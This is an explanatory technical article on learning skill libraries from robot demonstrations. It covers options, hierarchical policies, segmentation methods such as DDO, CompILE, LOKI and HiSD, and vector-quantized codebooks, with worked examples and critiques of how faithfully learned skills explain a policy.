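# Skill libraries learned from demonstrations, and what they reveal about a policy

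## Policies that choose a skill, then an action

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. Typically, a person steers a robot arm through a task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and motor movements. Engineers train a neural network to produce the same movements. Long tasks are hard to learn this way because they combine several jobs, so some researchers split the network in two. One part picks a skill, such as closing a drawer, from a finite list, and the other turns that skill into motor commands.

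The list is a skill library. Because a person can count its entries, name them and run them one at a time, the people who build such models often call them interpretable. *LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) stands for Learning Interpretable Skill Abstractions, and *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes an upper network that predicts "interpretable, discrete skills". Whether the library explains why the robot acts as it does is harder to establish, and depends on how the policy's two parts fit together.

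### Copying an expert

At each time step, the agent, here a robot, receives a state s, such as its joint angles or a camera image, and takes an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produced. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state.

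Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state at each recorded step. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that policies that output probabilities are trained by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, −Σ log π(a|s). A step adds about 0.1 to this loss if the network gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. When actions are continuous, many systems instead penalise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions, as Chen and colleagues do.

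A well-known weakness of the method is that demonstrations cover only the states the expert visited. A small mistake, such as a slightly misaligned grasp, can put the robot in a state that no expert recorded, where its next action is a guess that may take it further off course. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews how fast these errors compound. In discrete settings, the gap between training error and execution error is at most quadratic in the length of the task, but in continuous control it can be exponential, and a better learning procedure alone does not remove the problem. Researchers therefore measure how often the robot completes the task when acting on its own, called closed-loop success, separately from how well it predicts recorded actions. Likewise, a skill that looks sensible on recorded data may fail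 when the robot acts on its own and its errors accumulate.

### Options

The standard formal account of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a course of action with three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which selects actions while the option runs;
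- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option called open-the-door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. Its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always lasts one step. Options can also time out, in which case stopping depends on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state.

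An agent with a set of options needs a second policy to choose among them. This usually works by call-and-return execution, which *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) describes as a loop in which the agent picks an option, follows that option's policy until the termination condition ends it, and picks again. The agent can't switch options in between, even if the situation changes. Sutton and colleagues also studied agents that abandon an option midway when they expect more reward from switching, but this requires estimates of future reward, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

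Few imitation models use the full definition of an option. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) observe in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, that researchers often let every option start anywhere and stop after a fixed number of steps. Garg and colleagues' model, for example, keeps each skill for a fixed number of steps, H, and then chooses again. Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) train a termination condition instead in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*.

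When a policy chooses a skill and then an action, the choice of skill may not be learned. *OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the options framework and reinforcement learning to adapt a single demonstration to new object positions. A language model proposes the order of the options before training, and the robot executes them in that order. The system learns only the duration of each option and a geometric correction to its motion, so the sequence of options is not evidence of what the robot learned in training.

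### The two-level formula

In an imitation model with a skill library, a code z (a discrete index, such as 14) stands for each skill. The selector π_H(z|s) gives the probability of each code in the current state, and the skill policy π_L(a|s,z) gives the probability of each action once the code is fixed. Adding up over the codes gives the policy as a whole:

π(a|s) = Σ_z π_H(z|s) π_L(a|s,z)

Many systems also take a written instruction. In *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026), for example, the upper policy predicts a skill from the task description and the current observation, and the lower policy receives that skill and the observation.

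Suppose a robot must fetch a key and open a door, and has one skill for each job. In the current state the selector gives "fetch" a probability of 0.8 and "open" the remaining 0.2. Under "fetch" the robot moves left with probability 0.9, and under "open" with probability 0.2. The chance that it moves left is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76.

We can also use these probabilities to infer the skill from the action. If the robot moves left, the probability that it was fetching is 0.72/0.76, or about 95%. If right is the only other move and the robot takes it, that probability drops to one in three.

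If the skill policy instead moves the robot left with probability 0.76 under either code, the overall probability is still 0.76 and the selector still gives "fetch" a probability of 0.8, but the choice of skill no longer affects this action. An observer who saw only the robot's movements in this state could not tell the two models apart. Behaviour cloning can't distinguish them either, because demonstrations contain states and actions but usually no codes. The cloning loss therefore depends only on the left-hand side of the formula, not on how the right-hand side is split between the selector and the skill policy. That split must be determined by the architecture, by behaviour in other states, or by extra training terms such as the one Garg and colleagues add for vector quantization, the step that replaces the selector's raw output with the nearest entry in a learned list. There is a separate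 literature on whether the data can ever determine the skills uniquely.

*A Matrix Splitting Perspective on Planning with Options* (Bacon and Precup, 2016) states explicitly that the formula describes the policy exactly when the agent reconsiders its choice of option at every step, which the paper calls gating. Under call-and-return, the action also depends on which option is already running, so there may be no equivalent rule that depends on the state alone. Sutton and colleagues had explained in a footnote that picking up an object and putting it down can pass through the same intermediate state but call for different actions there.

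To see the size of the effect, suppose the key-and-door robot has the same probabilities in the next state. If it chooses a skill anew at each step, it moves left twice in a row with probability 0.76 × 0.76, about 0.58. If it commits to one skill for both steps, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2², about 0.66. Bacon and Precup note that the usual theory applies again if the active skill is counted as part of the state. Similarly, logging the active skill along with what the robot saw helps anyone trying to explain its behaviour.

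The selector in Garg and colleagues' model computes a vector and picks the nearest code in the list, so for any given input one code has probability 1 and the rest have 0. A bar chart of how often such a model uses each code therefore counts its choices over many inputs, and does not show how undecided the selector was on any one of them.

### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory recur in work on skill libraries. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a choice is, on average:

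H(z) = −Σ_z p(z) log₂ p(z), in bits.

A selector that always picks the same skill has an entropy of 0 bits. One that picks evenly between two skills has an entropy of 1 bit, and the key-and-door selector, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, has about 0.72 bits. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) applies the same measure to actions, where entropy is high if a policy spreads its probability widely and low if it nearly always takes the same action.

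Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For codes z and instructions l, Garg and colleagues write it as I(z,l) = H(z) − H(z|l), where H(z) is the uncertainty about the code and H(z|l) is the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is known. If half the instructions are "get the key", half are "open the door", and each always leads to its own code, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is 0 if the selector ignores the instruction and picks either code with equal probability, and about 0.28 bits if it picks the matching code 80% of the time.

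These numbers do not measure what each code makes the robot do. Swapping the names of the two codes, or having the robot turn in circles under both, would not change the mutual information between code and instruction.

### What an observer can read

An observer can examine three things in a model of this kind: the meaning someone has attached to each code, the selection distribution (how often the selector chooses each code, overall or for a given state, task or instruction), and the behaviour of each skill policy when it runs. Any of them can be used to explain what the robot did. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produces the behaviour, which is a stricter requirement than sounding plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate faithfulness from the other virtues of an interpretation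 and to grade it by degree, since an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet. Grading suits skills well because a skill's name can be right in most states and wrong in a few.

Garg and colleagues assign each code a meaning by counting which instruction words occur alongside it, and their code 14 goes with words about closing a drawer. A name chosen this way is faithful to the extent that it predicts what the robot will do under the code, including in situations that differ from the recordings. For example, if the key lay to the robot's left in every demonstration, a code named "fetch" might stand for "go to the key" or simply for "go left". The recordings fit both readings, but the two would predict different movements if the key were on the right. Training does not generally prevent this ambiguity. Klissarov and colleagues point out that when a method infers its codes from behaviour,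 the inference enforces only that different codes go with distinguishable behaviour, not that the distinctions are ones a person would draw.

The selection distribution needs a different test, which is whether choosing another skill would have changed the movement. "The robot went left because it chose to fetch" is not a faithful explanation in the variant where both skills move left with probability 0.76, because the other choice would have led to the same movement. Architecture can partly ensure that the choice matters. In Garg and colleagues' model, the skill policy never receives the instruction, so the instruction can influence the action only through the code. But the skill policy does receive the camera image directly. If an open drawer in view always meant that the task was to close it, the skill policy could learn to act on the image and depend little on the code. Even a choice that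 does affect the movement is only a partial explanation, since a probability of 0.8 for "fetch" doesn't show what in the state led the selector to favor it.

A natural way to study a skill policy is to hold one skill code fixed and watch what the robot does. The real network produces this behaviour, so it is hard to dismiss. But it explains how the robot ordinarily acts only if the skill behaves the same way in the states where the selector normally chooses it, and for as long as it normally runs. A skill that runs longer than usual can carry the robot into situations where the selector would already have switched to another skill.

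### The demonstrator and the network

Much of the confusion about skill libraries comes from treating two questions as one, though a good answer to either can be a poor answer to the other. The first is how the demonstrator's behaviour is structured, including whether they worked in distinct phases, where those phases began and ended, and which of them recur across tasks. The second is how the trained network computes its actions.

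A person who always fetches the key and then opens the door works in two phases. A single network with no skill library could still copy that person perfectly without an internal marker for "now fetching", because the state already shows whether the key is in the gripper. Conversely, a two-level network has to output some code at every choice, so it will divide up even the recordings of a person who stirred a pot for ten minutes without a break.

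Published methods differ in whether their skills are better evidence about the demonstrations or about the policy. Zhu and colleagues cut the demonstrations into segments and label them before they train the final policy, and they require all demonstrations of the same task to share one standard sequence of skills. If someone did the steps in an unusual order, the labels would still show the standard order. The labels therefore give a simplified description of what the demonstrators did, and whether the policy relies on the same distinctions needs a separate test. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* also derives its skills before training the policy, from videos that have no recorded actions and can show people as well as robots. Garg and colleagues train the selector, the codes and the skill policy together. Their codes take whatever form helps the network predict actions, so they are more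 closely tied to how the network works, but there is less reason to expect them to follow the demonstrator's own phases.

One can show that a segmentation captures the demonstrator's behavior by comparing it with boundaries that people marked by hand, without running the policy. But to show that a code affects the network's decisions, one has to override it and see whether the robot behaves differently.

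## Dividing demonstrations into skills

A demonstration is one unbroken recording, so before a network can learn drawer-closing as a separate skill, something has to determine which steps belong to it. Predicting the expert's actions well is not enough to identify those steps. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (Fox, Stoica and colleagues, 2017) shows this with two extremes. At one extreme, a flexible enough network can imitate the whole task as a single skill that never ends. At the other, each skill can consist of one action and last one step, which leaves all the decisions to the selector. Both can represent the expert's policy exactly, but neither reveals anything about its structure.

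Every method for dividing demonstrations into skills needs something besides imitation to set the size of each skill. It may be a limit on the number or length of skills, a hand-written rule, or a person or AI model that labels the recordings. An observer needs to know which the method uses, because a boundary between skills may reflect the designer's settings rather than how the demonstrator behaves.

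### Fixed windows

The simplest solution is to give every skill the same length. Garg and colleagues' model fixes this length at H steps, so no network has to learn when a skill ends. The skill boundaries are therefore set in advance, and the data determine only which code is assigned to each window.

Fixed windows of H steps don't account for people working at different speeds. Suppose H is 10 and two people each open a drawer and then reach for a cup. If the first person takes 20 steps to open the drawer, a boundary falls exactly between opening and reaching. If the second takes 25, the third window contains the last five steps of opening and the first five of reaching. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* criticises earlier systems on this point because two recordings of the same behaviour can end up with very different skill representations.

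Skills can still last longer than H, because the selector can pick the same code several times in a row. An observer can then treat a change of code as a boundary between skills, but can locate that boundary only to the nearest multiple of H, and no skill can be shorter than H.

### Inferring the hidden skill

Discovery of Deep Options (DDO), an algorithm by Fox and colleagues, learns the boundaries and the skills together. It assumes that the demonstrator worked by call-and-return, with π_H(z|s) as the selector and β_z(s) as the probability that skill z ends on reaching state s. The recording does not show which skill was active or when the demonstrator switched, so DDO treats these as hidden variables and computes their probabilities.

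With K skills and T steps there are far too many possible histories to list. DDO instead sweeps through the recording once in each direction. The forward pass computes φ_t(z), which measures how well skill z at step t fits everything recorded before the action at that step. Leaving out the environment's own probabilities, which cancel later, the recursion is:

φ_0(z) = π_H(z|s_0)

φ_{t+1}(z′) = Σ_z φ_t(z) π_L(a_t|s_t,z) β_z(s_{t+1}) π_H(z′|s_{t+1}) + φ_t(z′) π_L(a_t|s_t,z′) [1 − β_{z′}(s_{t+1})]

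The sum covers every way of ending some skill and selecting z′, and the last term covers the case in which z′ was already running and continued. The backward pass computes ω_t(z), which measures how well skill z at step t fits the recording from that action onwards:

ω_{T−1}(z) = π_L(a_{T−1}|s_{T−1},z)

ω_t(z) = π_L(a_t|s_t,z) { β_z(s_{t+1}) Σ_{z′} π_H(z′|s_{t+1}) ω_{t+1}(z′) + [1 − β_z(s_{t+1})] ω_{t+1}(z) }

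The forward-backward algorithm computes u_t(z), the probability that skill z was active at step t given the whole recording. For each skill, it multiplies a forward term, computed from the recording up to step t, by a backward term, computed from the steps after t. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across the skills. The computing time grows with K²T, where K is the number of skills and T is the number of steps.

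Suppose the key-and-door robot moves left, left, right, right. As before, "fetch" moves left with probability 0.9 and "open" with probability 0.2, in every state. After each step, the current skill ends with probability 0.1, in which case the selector picks either skill with equal probability. Based on the first two moves alone, the probability that the robot was fetching at the second step is 94%. Once the backward pass takes the two right moves into account, this falls to 55%, because the robot could also have been following "open" throughout and happened to start with two left moves. If skills ended with probability 0.5 instead, switching would be more likely and the probability of fetching would be 77%. The inferred boundaries therefore depend on the current termination probabilities as well as on the actions.

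DDO then updates the networks. Two more probabilities come out of the same passes: v_t(z), that the demonstrator newly selected z at step t, and w_t(z), that z was active at step t and continued. Holding these fixed, the algorithm takes a gradient step to increase

Σ_t Σ_z { u_t(z) log π_L(a_t|s_t,z) + v_t(z) log π_H(z|s_t) + [u_t(z) − w_t(z)] log β_z(s_{t+1}) + w_t(z) log[1 − β_z(s_{t+1})] },

where the two termination terms stop one step before the end. Each skill policy learns most from the steps where its skill was probably active, the selector learns from probable switches, and the termination condition learns from probable endings and continuations. The algorithm repeats both stages with the improved networks. This is a variant of expectation-maximization, a standard method for models with hidden variables, which would fully re-optimise the networks each time instead of taking one gradient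 step. Whether such procedures converge to the right answer is a separate question.

Fox and colleagues tested DDO's boundaries on recordings of eight surgeons doing training exercises with a surgical robot. 72% of the boundaries DDO found had exactly one expert-marked boundary in a 300-millisecond window around them, compared with 14% for random guesses. This is good evidence that the algorithm found some of the structure in how the surgeons worked. But the score counts only the boundaries DDO proposed, so it would not drop if DDO missed many of the experts' boundaries.

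The boundaries between skills are learned from the data, but the same data can be divided in more than one way. In a simulated world of two rooms, DDO found one skill for moving from the left room to the right and another for moving back. When training started from pre-clustered data, it instead found one skill for leaving either room towards the centre and another for entering either room from the centre. Both pairs describe the same kind of behaviour, and an observer who saw only one pair might mistake it for the structure of the task.

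DDO's selector is also poor evidence about how the finished agent chooses skills. In some experiments, the researchers fixed the selector to pick every skill with equal probability, and this worked about as well for finding skills. They then trained a new high-level policy by reinforcement learning.

### How many skills

DDO's user must specify the number of skills. Krishnan, Fox and colleagues (2017), in *DDCO*, extended the algorithm to continuous robot movements and chose the number by cross-validation. For each candidate number, they trained a model on 90% of the demonstrations and measured how probable it made the remaining 10%. They repeated this ten times with different splits and kept the number with the best average. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushed a box, the model with that number of skills also earned the most reward.

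However, the number of skills depends partly on how expressive each skill policy is. On the box-pushing task, Krishnan and colleagues settled on five skills when each skill policy was linear and two when it was a small neural network. Linear policies can express less, so the algorithm needs more of them to cover the same behaviour.

The researchers also tried DDCO on a surgical robot that had to pick up a needle and insert it into artificial tissue. Two of its five skills roughly corresponded to grasping and lifting, and three to different ways of turning the needle. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3 for a single behaviour-cloned network and 6 for a separate network at each time step. These differences are not statistically significant.

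One version of DDCO lets the selector issue a motor command directly instead of choosing a skill. The selector did this more often when the library was small, because some states had no suitable skill. A list of skills for such a system leaves out part of what the robot does, so an observer should check how often the selector issues commands directly.

### Segmenting by reconstruction

DDO considers every possible history in its two passes. Kipf, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CompILE*, instead trained a network to guess the boundaries directly. It processes a recording as follows:

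1. A recurrent network reads the states and actions and gives each time step a probability of being the end of the first segment.
2. The network summarises that segment as one code from a finite set.
3. A skill policy receives the code and the recorded states, and tries to reproduce the segment's actions.
4. The model masks out the segment and repeats the process on the remainder, up to a preset number of segments, M.

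The difficulty lies in training step 1. A hard cut either falls at a given step or doesn't, so there is no gradient to show whether moving it slightly would help. CompILE therefore uses soft boundaries in training. If F_i(t) is the probability that boundary i falls at or before step t, then step t belongs to segment i with weight

[1 − F_i(t)] × Π_{j<i} F_j(t).

A step belongs to segment i if all earlier segments have ended and segment i has not. If the first boundary falls at step 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, steps 4 and 5 belong to the first segment with weights 0.75 and 0.25. Training multiplies the error in reproducing each action by this weight. If the first code predicts the action at step 5 badly and the second predicts it well, training shifts the boundary earlier.

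The model also includes a prior on segment length, a Poisson distribution centred near a chosen value λ. Kipf and colleagues added it to prevent both degenerate solutions, one-step segments and a single segment covering everything. The model learns the boundaries from the data, but the designer must first supply M and a typical segment length. In their main tests, the researchers gave the model the correct number of segments, which they describe as weak supervision.

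In one test, a simulated arm touched three coloured targets in a set order. CompILE recovered the exact boundaries with 62.0% accuracy, compared with 24.8% for a method that cuts wherever the next action is surprising. With five targets, CompILE's accuracy fell to 41.7%. When the researchers supplied the correct code labels for the subtasks during training, but not the boundaries, accuracy rose to 99.5% on three targets and 98.4% on five. Most of the difficulty was therefore in discovering what the subtasks were.

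A method can also find good boundaries without learning the expected meaning for each segment. In a grid world where an agent had to visit or pick up particular kinds of object, CompILE mostly learned codes for locations. For example, it could cut the recording where the agent finished with a tree but represent that segment as going to a certain part of the grid.

### Change points and merging in LOKI

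Other methods compute a signal along the recording and cut where the signal changes. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) describes a simple version for software agents. It cuts whenever two consecutive actions differ by more than a threshold, which comes from labelled data. This rule can split a single skill when the user switches from clicking to typing.

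LOKI, a system by Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, uses two signals and several rounds of correction. They tested it on 71 successful recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, about 24 for each of three tasks. Every task had four subtasks in a fixed order, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on the light and opening a hinged cabinet. Each recording had a weak label identifying its task, but no subtask labels.

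LOKI first trains a network to turn each transition (a state, an action and the next state) into a vector and match it to an entry in a codebook. The task label restricts which entries it can match. For every transition, LOKI then converts the distances to the K codebook vectors into probabilities,

p_t(k) = exp(−‖x_t − e_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x_t − e_j‖²),

where x_t is the transition's vector and e_k is codebook vector k, and computes their entropy. Suppose there are three codebook vectors. A transition equally far from all of them has an entropy of 1.58 bits. One that coincides with the first and has a squared distance of 4 from the others has about 0.26 bits. Low entropy indicates behaviour specific to one task, such as moving the kettle, and high entropy indicates behaviour that several tasks share, such as opening the microwave. A change-point algorithm cuts the recording where the entropy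 shifts.

This signal tracks how task-specific the behaviour is, so it can miss a change from one skill to another. For example, turning on the light and opening the hinged cabinet both occur in more than one task, and the entropy need not change between them. The signal also depends on which tasks are in the dataset. Moving the kettle would become a shared behaviour if the researchers added another task that included it.

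LOKI therefore makes finer cuts with a second network, which learns to reconstruct short windows of each piece. Its reconstruction error tends to spike when one skill ends and another begins, so LOKI places a candidate boundary at the start of each spike. This produces too many boundaries, sometimes several within a single subtask. To remove the extras, LOKI repeatedly clusters the segments and merges neighbours in the same cluster. It keeps every boundary that came from the entropy signal.

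Finally, LOKI chooses the most typical sequence for each task and makes all recordings of that task follow it. This step can add a boundary to a recording where the signals showed none, if other recordings of the task have one there. The initial boundaries come from the data, but this step guarantees that recordings of the same task agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that the demonstrators worked in the same way. This is probably a small problem here, because the researchers chose tasks with a fixed order.

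The same sequence then serves as the high-level policy. LOKI looks up the script for the current task and moves to the next skill when a learned termination condition ends the current one. It has no learned selector, so counting how often each skill runs would mostly reveal what is in the scripts.

The evidence for the resulting policy is limited. The termination condition was 93.7% accurate on held-out states, with a tolerance of four steps on either side of the true boundary. This figure is hard to interpret if it counts every state, because most states are not endings. In a 200-step recording with four endings, a classifier that never predicted an ending would be right 98% of the time.

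Zhu and colleagues also measured the squared error in predicting one step ahead. The average error was 6.94 for the version of LOKI that identifies skills by number and 7.76 for the version that uses continuous skill vectors. They write that the continuous version did better and explain why, but their table shows the opposite. The spread of the errors (15.3 and 9.69) is so large that neither ranking means much. Two other skill-based methods did worse, at 10.6 and 12.9. A flat policy with no skills did far better, at 2.09, so dividing the behaviour into skills made the recorded movements harder to predict.

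None of this measures closed-loop success. The authors claim high success rates in their abstract and conclusion, and say in the abstract that the skills solved a new task, but they report no task success rates in their experiments. The results support the claim that LOKI can find subtasks in a small, orderly dataset, but they don't show whether its policy can complete the tasks.

### Adaptive chunking

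*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (HiLAM), which learns its skills from video alone, needs no task labels. A pretrained network estimates the motion between frames, and HiLAM turns these estimates into feature vectors and compares each with the one before. It computes

p_t = ½ (1 − q_{t−1} · k_t),

where q_{t−1} and k_t are learned vectors of length 1 for the previous and current moments, and starts a new segment when p_t is at least 0.5. If the vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a dot product of 0.9, p_t is 0.05 and the segment continues. If the dot product is −0.2, p_t is 0.6 and a new segment begins. The network learns these vectors while it practises predicting the next motion, so segments can have any length.

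HiLAM's training loss includes a term that controls the average segment length, because without it the network might place a boundary at every step or none at all. *HiMem-WAM* (2026) uses nearly the same rule and sets an explicit target ratio of boundaries to steps. The number of boundaries therefore depends largely on a prior, while the data determine where they go.

The direct evidence that HiLAM's segments match meaningful skills is a set of example frames in which new segments begin as a gripper approaches, lifts and places a bowl, with no comparison to hand-marked boundaries. After pretraining on human videos, the policy had a 94% success rate on a set of long simulated tasks, but a flat policy with the same pretraining on estimated motions and no skills reached 91%. With pretraining on robot videos, finer and coarser segments both gave 90%. High task success is therefore weak evidence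 that a particular segmentation is the right one. HiLAM's skills are continuous vectors with no codebook, so an observer can't just list them.

### Gripper events and outside labels

In many robot tasks, the gripper provides a more obvious marker. When it closes, the robot has probably picked something up, and when it opens, the robot has probably let go. AtomSkill, a method from *Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), cuts demonstrations at these moments. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then describes and labels each segment but does not choose the boundaries. For the instruction "put rubbish in bin", the labels are "grasp" and "place".

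The segment labels affect what the system learns because training pulls together the representations of segments with the same label. On twelve simulated tasks, the average success rate was 15.8% with neither this training term nor a similar one for consistency over time, 70.0% with the label term alone, and 74.2% with both. The best competing method reached 68.6%. On three two-armed tasks with a real robot, the paper's table gives an average of 46.7%, but the individual success rates of 60%, 10% and 20% average to 30%. The advantage over the next-best method, at 13.3%, is therefore less clear than the reported average suggests.

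Splitting demonstrations where the gripper opens or closes fails when the important changes happen while it stays closed. The AtomSkill paper gives the example of spreading sauce, which has no clear transitions. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) still splits demonstrations at gripper events, producing seven kinds of segment, such as grasp, carry and release. An AI coding agent then writes programs to reproduce the segments that existing skills can't. The system tests each program on the same segment of up to three other demonstrations in which the object is at least 5 cm from its original position, and rejects the program if it works on none of them. This test can expose a program that merely replays one recording, which checking the segment boundaries alone would miss.

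Some recent systems let an AI model choose the boundaries between skills. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), an AI agent inspects the images and actions, decides how many skills there are, and sets the boundaries separately for each recording. The agent is also instructed to make neighbouring skills overlap substantially, so that each skill learns to handle an early or late handover. The steps in an overlap belong to both skills, so there is no single correct answer to which one the demonstrator was performing.

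Checking such labels requires looking at the recording. *MobiAgent* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a proposed segmentation makes sense, but the model receives only the written descriptions. It could detect that a robot seems to place a cup before picking it up, but not that a boundary is two seconds late.

Even human labels depend on conventions. *RoboAtom* (2026), a project that trains robots on human-annotated segments, instructs annotators to start a new segment only when the main skill changes. Approaching an object or hovering over it does not count as a change, and a "pick" segment may include holding the object still afterwards. Another project could reasonably start a new segment when the arm begins to move towards the next object. A method that placed its boundaries there would score badly against RoboAtom's labels, even though those boundaries would also be reasonable.

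### Grammars over segments

All of these methods produce a flat list of segments, but people often repeat whole sequences of segments. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) look for these sequences with HiSD, a system that works from observations alone.

HiSD first assigns every frame to one of at most K skills. It minimises the mismatch between each frame and its skill's typical appearance, plus a penalty for giving different labels to frames that are close together in time. The designer chooses the time range over which this penalty applies, which sets a rough minimum segment length. Another term discourages, but does not forbid, using some skills far more than others. The boundaries therefore come from visual changes in the data, smoothed by a prior.

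The system then reduces each run of identical labels to one symbol and compresses the resulting strings with the Sequitur algorithm. Whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols appears more than once, Sequitur replaces each occurrence with a new symbol, and it discards any new symbol that it uses only once. For example, it would rewrite "wood, table, wood, table, stone" as "X, X, stone", where X stands for "wood, table". Because new symbols can contain other new symbols, the result is a tree, with the whole episode at the top and individual skills at the bottom.

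Harvey and colleagues compared HiSD with two earlier methods, CompILE and OMPN, on Minecraft and a simpler game called Craftax. They measured the overlap between each method's segments and reference segments derived from game events, as a share of the two combined. When an agent always followed the same order of steps to make a stone pickaxe, HiSD scored 66%, CompILE 45% and OMPN 30%, even though the older methods also received the recorded actions and the correct order of subtasks. On the easiest task, which involved only two skills, CompILE scored 76% and HiSD 63%.

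The trees were less reliable than the segments. Every pickaxe episode followed the same order, so the reference labels gave one tree for all 500 episodes, but HiSD produced 36 different trees and OMPN produced 500. In Minecraft, with skills grouped into 14 categories, the reference labels gave 151 trees for 500 episodes and HiSD gave 500. Sequitur treats every symbol as correct, so one mislabelled moment can change the tree. A hierarchy from one episode is weak evidence of how the demonstrator organised the task unless similar episodes yield the same one.

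The trees can still help an agent learn. The researchers turned the skills and their combinations into options and trained an agent to make a wooden pickaxe in Craftax. It learned faster with the combinations than with the individual skills alone, and came close to an agent that used the reference hierarchy.

### Learning when to stop

A segmentation algorithm can use the whole recording to place a boundary, including what happened afterwards. But unless skills last a fixed time, a robot needs a termination condition that uses only the present and the past. The boundaries in a labelled recording may therefore differ from the moments when the robot switches skills.

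DDO learns its termination condition along with the skills, but Kipf and colleagues had to train a separate network to reproduce CompILE's boundaries without seeing later steps. This network sometimes made mistakes in the grid world when the agent walked over one object on its way to another, because at that moment it looks the same as a deliberate visit.

LOKI decides when to end a skill using a classifier trained with the last state of each segment as an example of stopping and every other state as an example of continuing. The classifier's input is the state but not the active skill, so it could end the cabinet-opening skill too early if the arm passes through a position where another skill normally ends. HiSD trains a separate classifier for each skill and treats the states before the last one as unlabelled, not as examples of continuing. Leaving them unlabelled is more cautious, because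 the recordings do not show that stopping one step earlier would have been wrong.

In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) learned where skills can start and end. They used a statistical method that infers the number of skills from the data, then drew one boundary around each skill's typical start states and another around its typical end states. In a simulated building with four rooms, the skills ended in or near the doorways, much like options that researchers had designed by hand. The start states covered only the paths between doorways, whereas the hand-designed options could start anywhere in a room. Cockcroft and colleagues had discarded trajectories with uncommon end states, which favours places that many routes pass through. Their abstract describes the demonstrations as human, but the 5,000 trajectories came from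 a reinforcement-learning agent.

In AtomSkill, the skill policy predicts both its next movements and the pose in which the current skill should finish. The system selects a new skill once the next movement is close enough to that pose, so it doesn't use a separate classifier. Adding the pose prediction raised average success only from 73.3% to 74.2%. Success rose on tasks that require precise positioning and fell slightly on the others. The predicted pose also shows an observer where the skill is heading before the robot gets there, which a stop signal does not.

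## Learning a finite codebook of skills

To turn demonstration segments into a library of skills that a person can count, a model has to map many slightly different situations to the same entry. No two recordings of someone closing a drawer are identical, so a network could otherwise represent each one differently and never reuse anything. The usual method is vector quantization, which replaces a network's continuous output with the nearest of K learned vectors.

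Having to pick one codebook entry can also improve control. *A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes robots that take objects apart and must choose between distinct strategies, such as which way to pry. If half the demonstrations pry left and half pry right, a network that minimises squared error will predict the average, which pries in neither direction. If each strategy has its own code, the skill policy can learn them separately.

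### Finding the nearest vector

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, developed the standard method of learning a codebook for images, speech and video. Their model, the VQ-VAE, has an encoder that turns an input into a vector, a codebook whose nearest entry replaces that vector, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the entry. In a skill library, the selector serves as the encoder and the skill policy as the decoder, and the model has to reproduce the expert's actions instead of its input.

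If z̃ is the selector's raw output and e_1, …, e_K are the codebook vectors, the chosen code is

k = argmin_j ‖z̃ − e_j‖²

and the skill policy receives e_k instead of z̃.

Suppose there are three codes, with vectors e_1 = (1, 0), e_2 = (0, 1) and e_3 = (−1, −1), and the selector outputs (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances are 0.13, 1.13 and 4.93, so the model picks code 1 and passes (1, 0) to the skill policy. An output of (0.6, 0.1) would also give code 1, so the skill policy would receive the same vector.

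A small difference in output changes the code only near a border between codes. The outputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), for example, are almost identical but lead to codes 1 and 2. To see that either choice was close, an observer has to record the distances as well as the codes.

### Training through a hard choice

A small change in the selector's output usually leaves the code unchanged, so the true gradient of the action error with respect to that output is zero almost everywhere, and the selector can't learn from it. Van den Oord and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator. It computes the gradient of the error with respect to the vector that the skill policy receives, then applies that gradient to z̃ as if there were no quantization step.

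In the example, suppose the gradient at (1, 0) is (0.5, −1), meaning that a smaller first coordinate and a larger second one would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the selector's output moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.75, 0.4), and the code is still 1. If the gradient stays the same, the fourth step reaches (0.6, 0.7), which is closer to e_2, so the model switches to code 2. In practice, training changes the network's weights, and the output moves as a result.

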